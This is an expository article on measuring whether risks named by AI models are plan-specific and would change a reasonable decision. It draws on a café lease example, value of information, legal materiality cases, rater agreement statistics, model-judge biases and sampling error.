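A model judge may accept irrelevant risks even more often. Tirupathi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 120 pairs of risks and AI applications that ChatGPT had written to be unrelated, such as unfair discrimination and a lane-changing system. The model labeled the risk relevant in 32 pairs when told that it applied, and in 55 when told that it didn't. Some of those answers may be defensible, since no human expert had established that the risks were irrelevant. But a judge that accepts risks this readily could raise an assistant's measured precision even if its warnings hadn't improved.

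## Would the named risk change a reasonable decision?

An expert may agree that a café's costs could exceed its budget and still advise the owner to go ahead exactly as planned. To judge whether a warning is useful, a researcher has to examine what the owner would do differently after hearing it.

A named risk is relevant to the decision if it changes the best action for a reasonable person in that position. The owner might abandon the plan, postpone the opening, or add a safeguard such as a break clause in the lease.

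### How likely does the closure have to be?

Suppose the second café earns £60,000 in its first year if the street stays open and loses £100,000 if the street closes. The landlord will add a break clause for £5,000, which would cut the loss from a street closure to £10,000. If the café doesn't open, it earns and loses nothing.

Let p be the owner's probability that a closure will take away the first quarter's trade. The owner already knew about the road works but may not have connected them with the opening date, so a warning can still raise p. In thousands of pounds, the expected results are:

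opening as planned = 60 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 60 − 160p

opening with the clause = 55 × (1 − p) − 15 × p = 55 − 70p

The 55 and the 15 include the price of the clause. The two options are equally good when 90p = 5, so the clause becomes the best choice once p passes 5.6%. Above 78.6%, the owner does best not to open, even with the clause.

| p | Open as planned | Open with the clause | Don't open | Best action |
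|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 51.5 | 0 | Open as planned |
| 10% | 44 | 48 | 0 | Open with the clause |
| 50% | −20 | 20 | 0 | Open with the clause |
| 90% | −84 | −8 | 0 | Don't open |

A warning that raises p from 5% to 10% should therefore lead the owner to pay for the clause, which improves the expected result by £4,000 (48 − 44). Raising p from 10% to 50% is a much larger change in the estimate, but an owner who has already chosen the clause should keep it. A warning that leaves p at 5% and adds no information about the stakes doesn't change the decision, even if it describes the street precisely.

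Whether a named risk would change the decision also depends on which options the researcher allows. If the owner could only open as planned or not open at all, p would have to reach 37.5% before the plan stopped being worthwhile, so an increase from 5% to 10% would not change the decision. Researchers who ask only whether the person should go ahead will miss most warnings that call for a safeguard.

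How far p should move depends on how selectively the assistant gives the warning. If it warns every shop owner about street closures, its warning is no evidence that this street will close. To justify a move from 5% to 10%, the assistant must be about twice as likely to give the warning when a closure is coming as when it isn't. Specificity matters partly because a warning that would fit any shop gives the owner little information about their own street, though it can remind them of a risk they had forgotten.

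### What an answer from the council is worth

The *value of information* is the most that someone should pay to learn something before they decide. It is the average value of the best action once they know the answer, minus the value of the best action now. In symbols, with x for the possible answers, a for the possible actions and E for the expected value:

value of information = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ E(a given x) − maxₐ E(a)

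Suppose p is 10% and the council can say for certain whether it will close the street. Without the council's answer, the owner's best action is to open with the clause, for an expected 48. If the council says the street will stay open, the owner can skip the clause and earn 60. If it says the street will close, the owner can stay out and lose nothing. With the answer, the owner can expect to earn 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54, so the council's answer is worth 54 − 48 = 6, or £6,000.

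A phone call costs far less than that, so the most useful form of the warning is probably "ask the council for its dates before you sign". If the owner would do the same thing whatever the council answered, the value of information would be zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used a related measure to choose forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters* (people with an excellent forecasting record) about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewers asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would most change the person's estimate, rather than asking for a list of dangers. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't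 happen.

The researchers scored each question by how much, on average, its answer would change a forecaster's belief. A question about an event that would transform the forecaster's view but will almost certainly never happen gets a low score. They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. For questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

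Eight people is a very small group, and they spent a minute or less on each forecast. They also only predicted how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking those predictions as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The interview method would still transfer easily to plans. A researcher could ask experienced café owners what they would need to learn about this plan to change their advice, which should produce fewer stock risks than asking what could go wrong. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over more likely but duller ones, so the researcher may need to steer café owners away from fires and floods.

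The institute's score measures changes in belief, though, and the owner needs to know about changes in action. It uses *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a belief that moves from q to r, the formula is:

r × ln(r / q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r) / (1 − q))

A belief score gives 0.02 for moving p from 5% to 10% and 0.51, about 25 times as much, for moving it from 10% to 50%. Yet only the smaller move changes what the owner should do, so the score can rank warnings in the wrong order for a user deciding whether to sign a lease. It suits researchers who want to understand a disagreement or who don't yet know what the options are.

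### Generic warnings can be decisive

A named risk can combine specificity and decision relevance in four ways.

| | Changes the best action | Doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | The road works will delay your morning milk delivery by a few minutes |
| **Generic** | You have no cash reserve | Some equipment may need repair in the first year |

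"You have no cash reserve" applies to many plans, but it can matter more than any other risk the assistant names. Suppose that without a reserve, a loss of £100,000 would also force the owner's first café to close, bringing the total loss to £300,000. Opening as planned is now worth 60 − 360p. If the owner can still absorb the smaller loss, opening with the clause is worth 55 − 70p, as before. Opening with the clause is the best choice when p is between 1.7% and 78.6%. When p is 5%, it is worth 51.5, compared with 42 for opening as planned.

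This warning told the owner nothing new about the street and did not change p. It changed the decision by changing how much a closure would cost. If most of the comparison plans also lacked a reserve, a swap test would score the warning near zero, and a developer who trained an assistant on that score alone would teach it to leave out good advice.

The entries in the table also apply only to this owner. An owner with £500,000 in the bank can ignore the warning about reserves, while one with a single old coffee machine might buy a service contract after reading the warning about equipment.

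### What companies and doctors have to disclose

Courts face a similar problem when a company or a doctor leaves out a risk, since nobody can mention every risk. They ask whether the omitted risk was *material*, which roughly means important enough to matter to the person making the decision.

For US investors, the test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued because the companies' joint statement left out several facts. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important in deciding how to vote.

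The lower court had used a looser test, which covered any fact that a shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court rejected it, partly because managers who feared being sued could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A developer who rewarded an assistant for naming every risk that might matter could similarly expect long lists of trivial risks.

Under the Court's test, the shareholder has to show that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to shareholders, not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The Court said that ideally a judge might work out whether shareholders would have approved the deal with full information, but that nobody can determine this with certainty. Legal materiality is therefore broader than decision relevance, because it includes a fact that a shareholder would weigh seriously before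 voting the same way.

The total mix is a useful idea for named risks because it accounts for what the person already knows. TSC's shareholders were not told that National's president chaired TSC's board. But they could read in the statement that National owned 34% of the company and that five of the ten directors were National's nominees, including its president. The Court therefore would not rule that the missing fact was obviously important. Similarly, an owner who has read that the closure will remove their passing trade learns little from a second warning that barriers will stand outside the door.

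The importance of another omission in the case depended on the surrounding numbers. TSC's shareholders were to receive National shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price) worth more than their own shares. The companies did not disclose that an investment bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50, below the market price of $5.25. The lower court calculated that at $3.50, the shareholders' gain on ordinary shares fell from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the gain was still 14% at the share prices on the day they set the terms. The valuation might well change a shareholder's vote if it cut the gain to 2%, but might not if the gain was still 14%. The Supreme Court left the question for trial.

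In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court extended the same test to securities fraud. For an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, it weighed the event's probability against its size, much as in the café calculation.

A US appeals court had already taken a similar approach for patients in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), where the test was what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. The UK Supreme Court adopted a version of this test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes and faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't warn her. The doctor said her policy was to withhold this information because most women who heard it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.

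The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. It refused to set a percentage above which doctors must disclose a risk. Instead, it listed things that affect a risk's significance, including what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefits of the treatment, and the alternatives and their risks. The café calculation has a number for each of these. The 5.6% threshold comes from the loss, the earnings and the price of the clause, and a different owner would have a different threshold.

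The court in *Montgomery* also said that identifying an operation's risks is a matter of medical expertise, but that deciding which of them to discuss with the patient is not purely a medical question, because the patient's decision may depend on non-medical reasons. Likewise, a list from experienced café owners can show what goes wrong in cafés, but the owners can't decide on their own which of those things matter to this user.

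### Whose position?

The two courts define the reasonable person differently. A company sends one statement to thousands of shareholders, so the reasonable shareholder has no particular debts or family. In the medical case, the reasonable person has the patient's own circumstances, because the doctor is talking to one patient. An assistant's reply to the café owner is more like the doctor's conversation, so the reasonable person should have this owner's lease, savings and opening date, but not the owner's mistakes, such as a belief that landlords never agree to break clauses.

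The second part of the *Montgomery* test also counts a risk that matters to the particular owner, even if most owners would dismiss it, provided the adviser knows or should know that it matters. For example, if the owner has said that they would never forgive themselves for laying off staff, a risk to the staff's jobs counts. An assistant can't be expected to guess what matters to the owner, but it can ask.

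In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's circumstances affect safety ratings of advice. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of the invented users.

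Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". The same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and between 5 and 6 for users with low vulnerability. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects.

The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question so the models could adapt their advice. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. But the comparison was weak, because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money.

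Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, and they advise caution about the exact size of the gap. Part of the gap may also arise simply because the judge gives any advice a lower score when the profile describes someone in debt and poor health. Giving the judge the profile of a different but equally vulnerable user would test this. If the score fell just as far, the drop would reflect vulnerability in general rather than a conflict between the advice and the original user's circumstances.

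Although the study rated the safety of advice and not whether a risk would change a decision, it is still a good reason to give raters the user's circumstances as well as the plan. A rater who knows only that someone wants to open a second café will probably assume the owner has ordinary savings, and see little need for the assistant to mention a missing reserve. The researcher should record separately whether the assistant had the same information, since it may have missed a risk because the question left out the crucial fact.

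### Asking for a decision before and after

A researcher can test whether a named risk changes a decision by giving the same plan to new readers, whereas a court can't rerun a shareholder vote with the missing fact included. Each rater reads the café plan and the owner's circumstances, then chooses whether the owner should open as planned, open with a break clause, postpone, or not open at all, or writes in another option. The rater then reads one named risk and chooses again.

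Some people will change their answer because the researcher asked twice, and others because any warning makes them nervous, so the test needs control groups. One group reads a risk written for a different plan, with identifying names removed as in a swap test. Another reads nothing new and chooses again. This invented example shows how the results might look with 100 raters in each group.

| What the raters read | Changed their choice | Above the other plan's risk |
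|---|---|---|
| The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | 40% | 28 points |
| You have no cash reserve | 35% | 23 points |
| Costs may exceed the budget | 15% | 3 points |
| A risk written for the software migration | 12% | – |
| Nothing new | 8% | – |

With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 28 points is about 12 points either way, and the 3 points could easily be due to chance.

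The choice of control risk strongly affects the result. If the researcher had picked "You have no cash reserve" from the bookshop's list, 35% of the control group would have changed their minds, and the difference between the closure and the control would have shrunk to 5 points. The closure would then have seemed unimportant only because the control risk was also a good reason to reconsider. A warning about lost invoices has a different problem. Raters may dismiss it as an obvious mistake, so it shows little about how they react to a plausible warning. The researcher should check beforehand whether the control risk applies to the café, use several control risks, and publish the raw percentages.

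The test should include only risks that have passed a factual check, because the false claim about banks calling in existing loans would probably change more minds than the closure would.

A warning can also change a decision for the worse. At p = 10%, a rater who responds to the closure warning by choosing the clause gains the owner an expected £4,000. A rater who is frightened into staying out costs the owner £44,000 compared with ignoring the warning. So alarming language could raise the score while making decisions worse. Nobody knows these figures for a real plan, but experts could agree in advance on which responses would be sensible, and the researcher could count only changes towards those.

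Raters should also read the warning as the assistant wrote it, because a researcher who tidies the wording may be testing a different risk. The lower courts in *Montgomery* made a similar mistake. They concluded that Mrs Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean if she had known the risk, but they were considering the very small risk of a grave injury to the baby. The doctor should have told her about the much larger risk of shoulder dystocia and its possible consequences.

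People can call a risk important even if it wouldn't affect their decision. Most would call "costs may exceed the budget" and "a recession would reduce your customers' spending" important, but few owners would change their plans after reading either. Asking raters how important each risk is would be much easier than asking whether it would change a decision, but the question resembles the "might consider important" test that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected as too loose. Raters also often disagree about how much a criticism matters, and on an importance scale each of them has to decide what a 4 out of 5 means.

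Asking about importance does have one advantage over asking only for a choice. A rater who chose the break clause from the start will make the same choice after reading about the closure, even if it greatly strengthens the case for the clause. One solution is to also ask raters for the most the owner should pay for the clause, which can rise while their choice stays the same. That maximum is £4,500 when p is 5%, £9,000 at 10% and £25,000 at 50%.

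Raters are still deciding how to spend somebody else's money, so those who recommend a £5,000 clause might decide differently if they had to pay for it themselves.

### Criticisms that authors answer with a revision

Peer review offers some evidence about people with a stake in the decision. Authors who submit a paper to a conference can reply to the reviewers, and they often say what they will change. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split the reviews of 15,819 papers into single criticisms and matched each one to the part of the authors' reply that dealt with it, which produced about 40,000 pairs. Human checkers found the matching accurate, with an F1 score of 0.94.

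For a smaller test set, two people examined each of 2,000 pairs and kept 1,000. They kept a pair only if the reply dealt directly with the criticism and included a concrete revision, and if any later discussion still supported it. The checkers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84.

This comes closer to measuring whether a criticism would change a decision than counting how many reviewers made the same point, because it shows which criticisms the authors answered with work. But the replies only record what authors said, and the researchers did not check the finished papers. Authors also write these replies while reviewers are still deciding whether to accept the paper, so they may promise a change just to please a reviewer. Some changes are also minor, such as correcting a mislabelled chart, which authors will nearly always do when a reviewer points it out.

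Ma and colleagues used the pairs to train a small model to name weaknesses and suggest revisions. Human raters compared its suggestions with those of other systems, with ties counted as half a win. For usefulness in revising the paper, the small model had a win rate of 77.3% against DeepReviewer-14B, an earlier reviewing model, and 56.3% against GPT-5.1. For technical accuracy, it was about level with GPT-5.1, at 51.3%. In a separate check on 175 criticisms of newer papers, 28% of its outputs contained a technical error, though only 6.29% contained a severe one.

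Another of their checks resembles a swap test. The researchers asked the model about 360 weaknesses that the paper in question gave no reason to suspect. It correctly declined to criticise in 78.3% of cases and found fault in the rest. When the weakness was there, it answered 95.4% of the time, so it wasn't just declining every time.

The collection contains only weaknesses that authors could address by revising, so by design it leaves out some of the most serious criticisms, namely fatal flaws in a study's method and basic disputes about whether the work is new. A similar collection based on café owners' replies to warnings would include the warnings that led an owner to add a break clause or move the opening date, but would leave out any warning so serious that the owner should drop the plan.

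## How reliable are specificity scores?

A developer might report that 60% of the risks an assistant names are plan-specific. Before relying on that number, a reader needs to know whether other raters would give the same labels, whether the same rater would give them again, and whether the labels measure specificity at all. A score can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a program that labels a risk specific whenever it contains a number will give the same labels on every run, as will every copy of it, but it will wrongly label "the lease has no break clause" as not specific.

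### Do raters agree?

Two raters will agree on some risks by luck. Kappa removes this part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 risks and agree on 80. If each calls 60 risks specific, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. If each calls 90 risks specific, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of −0.11.

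For ratings on a scale, researchers often use *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 1 to 5, a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. Unweighted kappa treats both gaps as complete disagreement, so the two kinds of kappa aren't directly comparable.

Three studies show how much agreement between raters depends on what they judge. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers to questions about hazards such as hurricanes and droughts. Ten people rated 50 answers, two people to each, on whether the retrieved sources supported the details in the answer. In *Peer Reviewing Revisited* (Bucur, Kuhn and Ceolin, 2019), the three researchers themselves classified 450 comments from reviews of computer science articles. Ma and colleagues, who collected authors' replies that showed which criticisms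 led to revisions, also had two people rate AI-written criticisms in 100 cases.

| What people judged | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the weakness really in the paper? | Ma and colleagues | 0.74 (weighted) |
| Is the proposed fix technically sound? | Ma and colleagues | 0.68 (weighted) |
| Do the sources support the location? | Shomee and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Is the comment about spelling, style or content? | Bucur and colleagues | 0.68 |
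| Do the sources support the type of hazard? | Shomee and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Is the comment positive, neutral or negative? | Bucur and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Do the sources support the intensity? | Shomee and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Does the author have to act on the comment? | Bucur and colleagues | 0.37 |
| Do the sources support the timeline? | Shomee and colleagues | 0.26 |
| How much does the point affect the article's quality? | Bucur and colleagues | 0.03 |

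None of these raters did a swap test, so the table gives only a rough idea of what to expect. Raters mostly agreed when they could check the answer against a text, but they agreed far less about consequences. Bucur and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.42 across their four questions, which seems tolerable, but the kappa for one of those questions was only 0.03.

The kappa of 0.03 suggests that asking raters how important a risk is may be an unreliable way to score decision relevance. Bucur and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a five-point scale with no definition of each point, and to the number of options, which tends to lower kappa. The raters also seldom used 1 or 5, and unweighted kappa counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, so a weighted kappa might have been higher. Asking raters what the owner should do at least avoids the undefined numbers.

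Percent agreement can mislead even within one study. In *SCORE*, raters agreed on the hazard for 92% of answers and on the location for 86%, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly lower for the hazard. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 76% for the hazard and 56% for the location.

The low agreement on timelines came partly from an unclear rule. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", but the sources discussed effects over time without giving that range. The human raters marked the timeline supported because the answer mentioned one. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, marked it not applicable, and the smaller Qwen3-8B marked it unsupported. Raters assessing the café plan would disagree in the same way over a warning about the "first quarter" if the instructions didn't say whether dates must match exactly. A pilot round with difficult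 cases would expose such gaps while the instructions are still easy to change.

### Do model judges agree with people?

RevUtil is the best-known attempt to train a rater for this kind of task. In *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, Sadallah and colleagues (2025) collected 1,430 review comments labeled by people and about 10,000 more labeled by a model. They trained small models to score comments on four qualities, including actionability (whether the author can do something about the comment) and what they call grounding and specificity. The trained models agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did, and sometimes better.

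Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, used one of these models to study reviews from several large conferences. They report an average weighted kappa between its scores and human scores of 0.53 for grounding and 0.51 for actionability. That is modest for a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. This level of agreement may be enough for comparing conferences, because averaging over thousands of comments cancels much of the random error, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular warning deserves a café owner's attention.

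*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a similar result for long scientific answers. A judge can rank whole systems much as experts do while agreeing with them less about individual answers. A validation study that reports only how well a judge ranks assistants therefore gives little evidence of how reliably it scores single risks.

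In *SCORE*, the model judges came fairly close to the human raters but stayed below them on every detail.

| Detail | Two people | A person and GPT-4o | A person and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 75% | 59% |
| Timeline | 52% | 45% | 40% |

Shomee and colleagues don't report kappa between people and models. If the models used each label as often as people did, 88% agreement on the hazard would give a kappa of about 0.50, compared with 0.67 between two people.

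Many of the mismatches occurred on answers that the human raters also disagreed about. Shomee and colleagues conclude that their automated metrics are reasonable substitutes for human raters, mainly because the metrics matched or beat human agreement on two other qualities. For the relevance of an answer, for instance, the correlation was 0.22 between two people's ratings and 0.33 between a person's and GPT-4o's. A correlation of 0.22 is easy to beat, but such low agreement between people does suggest that the ambiguity lies in the question as much as in the model.

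In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a hazard-analysis tool that uses language models to list the ways a system could become unsafe. They checked whether its analyses covered 29 safety principles, once with a keyword search and once with GPT-4o as judge. Agreement between the two methods was low, with a kappa of 0.39 over 270 judgments. Both methods were automatic and no safety engineer scored the same analyses, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement with experts. It also concerns coverage, not specificity. Still, the study shows that two plausible methods can give quite different totals. On the eight principles about running AI tools, the keyword search found 6, 2, 3, 2 and 3 across five versions of the tool, while GPT-4o found 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both methods ranked the same version first.

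### Does the same score come back?

A researcher can check the judge's consistency by giving the judge the same risk again, and the assistant's by giving it the same plan again, since it may name different risks each time.

A judge can give consistent scores and still be wrong. When Woodrow and Piech asked GPT-5.2 for the same probabilities ten times, its rankings resembled one another much more than they resembled the human data. Human judges also need retesting. They could, for example, relabel a sample of risks a few weeks later, after they have forgotten their first answers.

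Tetteh and colleagues show why it matters to rerun the system under test. An early experiment suggested that their tool covered more principles when they gave it stronger rules. They reported that this effect disappeared when they reran the experiment with randomness turned down as far as possible. They then ran five versions of the tool three times each. With the full set of rules, the totals barely changed: the tool covered 12 or 13 of the 21 principles in one group and 3 of the 8 in the other every time. But which principles it covered changed from run to run, with a kappa of only 0.54, the lowest of the five versions.

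The same could happen with named risks. An assistant might name four risks per reply, 60% of them specific, in every run, but mention the street closure in only some runs. The owner will probably ask only once, so they might not hear about the closure.

Researchers should also say whether they report the average score across replies or the best one. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests a system for reviewing papers, generates four reviews of each paper and reports the average and the best separately. The gap can be large. If an assistant mentions the closure in 40% of its replies, the chance that at least one of four replies mentions it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

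### Does the score measure specificity?

Raters can agree with one another and share a mistake. Bucur and colleagues asked reviewers to classify one comment they had written, and eleven replied. The team compared these answers with its own labels and with those of other researchers, who gave 79 responses to a questionnaire. On whether the author had to act, the disagreement score between the two groups of readers was 0.17, where 0 means identical answers and 0.67 is what random answers would give. Both groups disagreed more with the original reviewers, scoring 0.26 and 0.29, so the readers seem to have misread the comments in a consistent way.

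Adding raters helped only a little. When Bucur and colleagues split the questionnaire responses into groups of three, the average disagreement with the reviewers on this question was 0.31, compared with 0.29 for all the responses combined. Eleven comments are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof of accuracy.

A score can also measure something different from what its name suggests. In *SCORE*, specificity means that an answer contains details that the retrieved sources support. Three copies of a model judge vote on each detail in each claim, and the final score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.6 for the hazard, 0.2 for the location, and 0.1 each for the timeline and intensity. The average excludes details that the answer doesn't mention.

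Under this measure, an answer that names only the hazard, with support from the sources, scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. An answer that adds a correct location and an unsupported date scores (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.89. The vaguer answer scores higher, even though the user's question may already have named the hazard. The measure helps catch invented details, but it can't show that a risk wouldn't fit another plan.

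Another part of *SCORE* is closer to a swap test. Shomee and colleagues changed the hazard or location in the question and compared the new answer with the old one. Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Gemini's were more generic. Gemini's answers also had lower specificity scores. The agreement between the two methods is evidence that the scores are valid, but with only two models it could easily be due to chance.

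RevUtil has a different limitation. According to Zhang and colleagues, its scorer is given the review comment but not the paper. It can detect whether a comment points to a particular passage, but not whether the passage has the fault described. Similarly, a scorer given only the warning that road works will keep the sign-fitter's van from the door can't detect that the sign is already up.

Zhang and colleagues argue that evidence for a judge's reliability applies only to the quality that researchers tested. They describe a comparison of systems that write literature surveys, in which one system scored 4.42 out of 5 for content and another scored 4.20. But when a model answered questions about the topic using only the surveys, the first system scored 1.97 out of 10 and the second scored 3.19. Similarly, a judge that agrees with people about the quality of advice may still score its specificity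 wrongly.

The most direct validity check is to have the judge score risks that the researcher has already labeled. These could include stock caveats, true risks that depend on one detail of the plan, and false risks full of details. A judge that can't tell these apart shouldn't be used to score other risks.

### Why users are poor judges

A classic experiment suggests that users would say yes far too often if they were simply asked whether a warning was about their plan. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual report. The reports were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

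Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*. Later experiments reproduced it and looked at what makes it stronger. Snyder (1974), in *Why Horoscopes Are True*, gave people the same horoscope but told them different things about its source. Those who believed it was based on their exact date of birth found it more accurate than those who believed it described people in general.

Forer's students may have been right that the statements were true of them, but they mistakenly took that accuracy as a sign that someone had written the report for them. Each student saw only one report, so they had nothing to compare it with. A café owner who reads "costs may exceed the budget" is in the same position. The owner has also just typed in the rent and the opening date, and entering these details, like giving a date of birth, is a reason to expect a tailored answer.

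These experiments were about personality, and people may judge a lease more objectively than their own character. Still, a high user rating is weak evidence of specificity unless the user has also rated something generic. A researcher could have users rate the assistant's risks alongside risks it named for other people's plans, as in a swap test. The researchers who rated GPT-4's feedback for Liang and colleagues were asked to compare it with human reviews, which gave them a better basis for judging it.

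### Long answers, familiar styles and lenient judges

Model judges tend to favour longer answers. Shomee and colleagues note that later versions of AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which models judge models, correct for this. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that people can have the same bias, citing research on needlessly padded reviews. They therefore count a review's separate points as well as its length.

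Keyword methods have a similar problem. Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool a 66-word and a 490-word description of the same system. The longer description added detail but no new components, yet the number of principles found in the resulting analysis doubled from 4 of 8 to 8 of 8. Part of the rise came from the analysis being longer, as the number of principles found per 100 unsafe actions listed rose by only about half, from 6.7 to 10.0.

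Scoring risks one at a time, each written at a similar length, removes some of this advantage, but an assistant can still pad a single risk with the owner's address and budget.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. To limit this, *ProReviewer* averages scores from three judges, none of which was the underlying model of a system that ProReviewer was compared against. In *SCORE*, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B both scored answers by GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o was the more lenient judge of specificity, but both judges ranked GPT-4o's answers above Gemini's, so favouritism by GPT-4o can't fully explain that ranking.

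Relevance scores were less stable across evaluators. To score relevance, the evaluating model generates a likely question from the answer, and the score depends on how close that question is to the original. With GPT-4o as evaluator, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.69 and Gemini's 0.68. With Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o's scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.83. A researcher who had used only GPT-4o would have missed Gemini's lead. The discrepancy could come from an evaluator scoring a familiar style higher or from some other difference between the evaluators, and two evaluators aren't enough to tell.

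Leniency does less harm when it affects every assistant equally. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of specific risks but also calls 30% of interchangeable ones specific. If 60% of an assistant's risks are truly specific, the judge will report:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 66%

An assistant with a true share of 40% will score 54% with the judge. The scores still rank the assistants correctly, but the measured gap between them is 12 points when the true gap is 20.

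Now suppose two assistants both have a true share of 60%, but one writes longer warnings, which the judge more often mistakes for specific ones. If the judge accepts 50% of that assistant's interchangeable risks as specific, the assistant's measured share is 0.54 + 0.20 = 74%, against 66% for the other. The 8-point difference comes entirely from the judge's mistakes. Collecting more plans won't fix this, so the researcher has to measure those mistakes separately for each assistant, using risks that people have labelled.

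### How large is the sampling error?

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of plans. Suppose the assistant names four risks for each of 50 plans, and 60% of the 200 risks are specific. If the risks were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

Risks for the same plan aren't independent, however. A long, detailed description gives the assistant more to work with, so one specific risk often comes with another. The *within-plan correlation* r measures this tendency, from 0 when risks for the same plan are no more alike than any others to 1 when they all get the same label. With N risks in total and m per plan:

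effective number of risks = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / effective number)

If r is 0.3, the 200 risks count as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 105 independent ones. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 105), or about 9 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and a researcher should estimate r from the labels.

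| Plans | Risks per plan | Total risks | Effective number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 129 | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 211 | 6.6 points |
| 175 | 4 | 700 | 368 | 5.0 points |

Doubling the number of plans cuts the margin of error by almost a third, while adding as many risks again to each plan barely reduces it. With 50 plans, the margin can't fall below about 7.4 points, however many risks each plan has.

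Comparing assistants requires even more data. If two assistants have shares near 60%, each measured on a different set of 50 plans, the margin on the difference is about 13 points, so a lead of 10 points could be luck. Giving both assistants the same plans usually reduces the margin, because they tend to be vague on the same ones. If their per-plan results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 9 points.

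Correcting for a judge's mistakes widens the margin of error again. In the example of the lenient judge, a measured share of 66% converts to a true share of (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. Dividing by the denominator, 0.60, also enlarges the margin of error, which is about 15 points for the corrected share with 105 effective risks, even if the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly.

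These margins don't cover the choice of comparison plans. If all 200 risks are moved to the same four plans, one unusual plan can shift every score. Repeating the calculation with several different sets of comparison plans would show how much the choice affects the scores.

### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a 45-question checklist for studies that use model judges. Researchers who complete it report the judge's exact version, date of access, settings and full prompt, and how they turned its output into a score. These details matter because companies can change or withdraw a model without notice. Researchers also report whether they tested the judge for validity and reliability and whether they present more than average results. Chehbouni and colleagues warn against assuming that a judge validated on one task will work on another.

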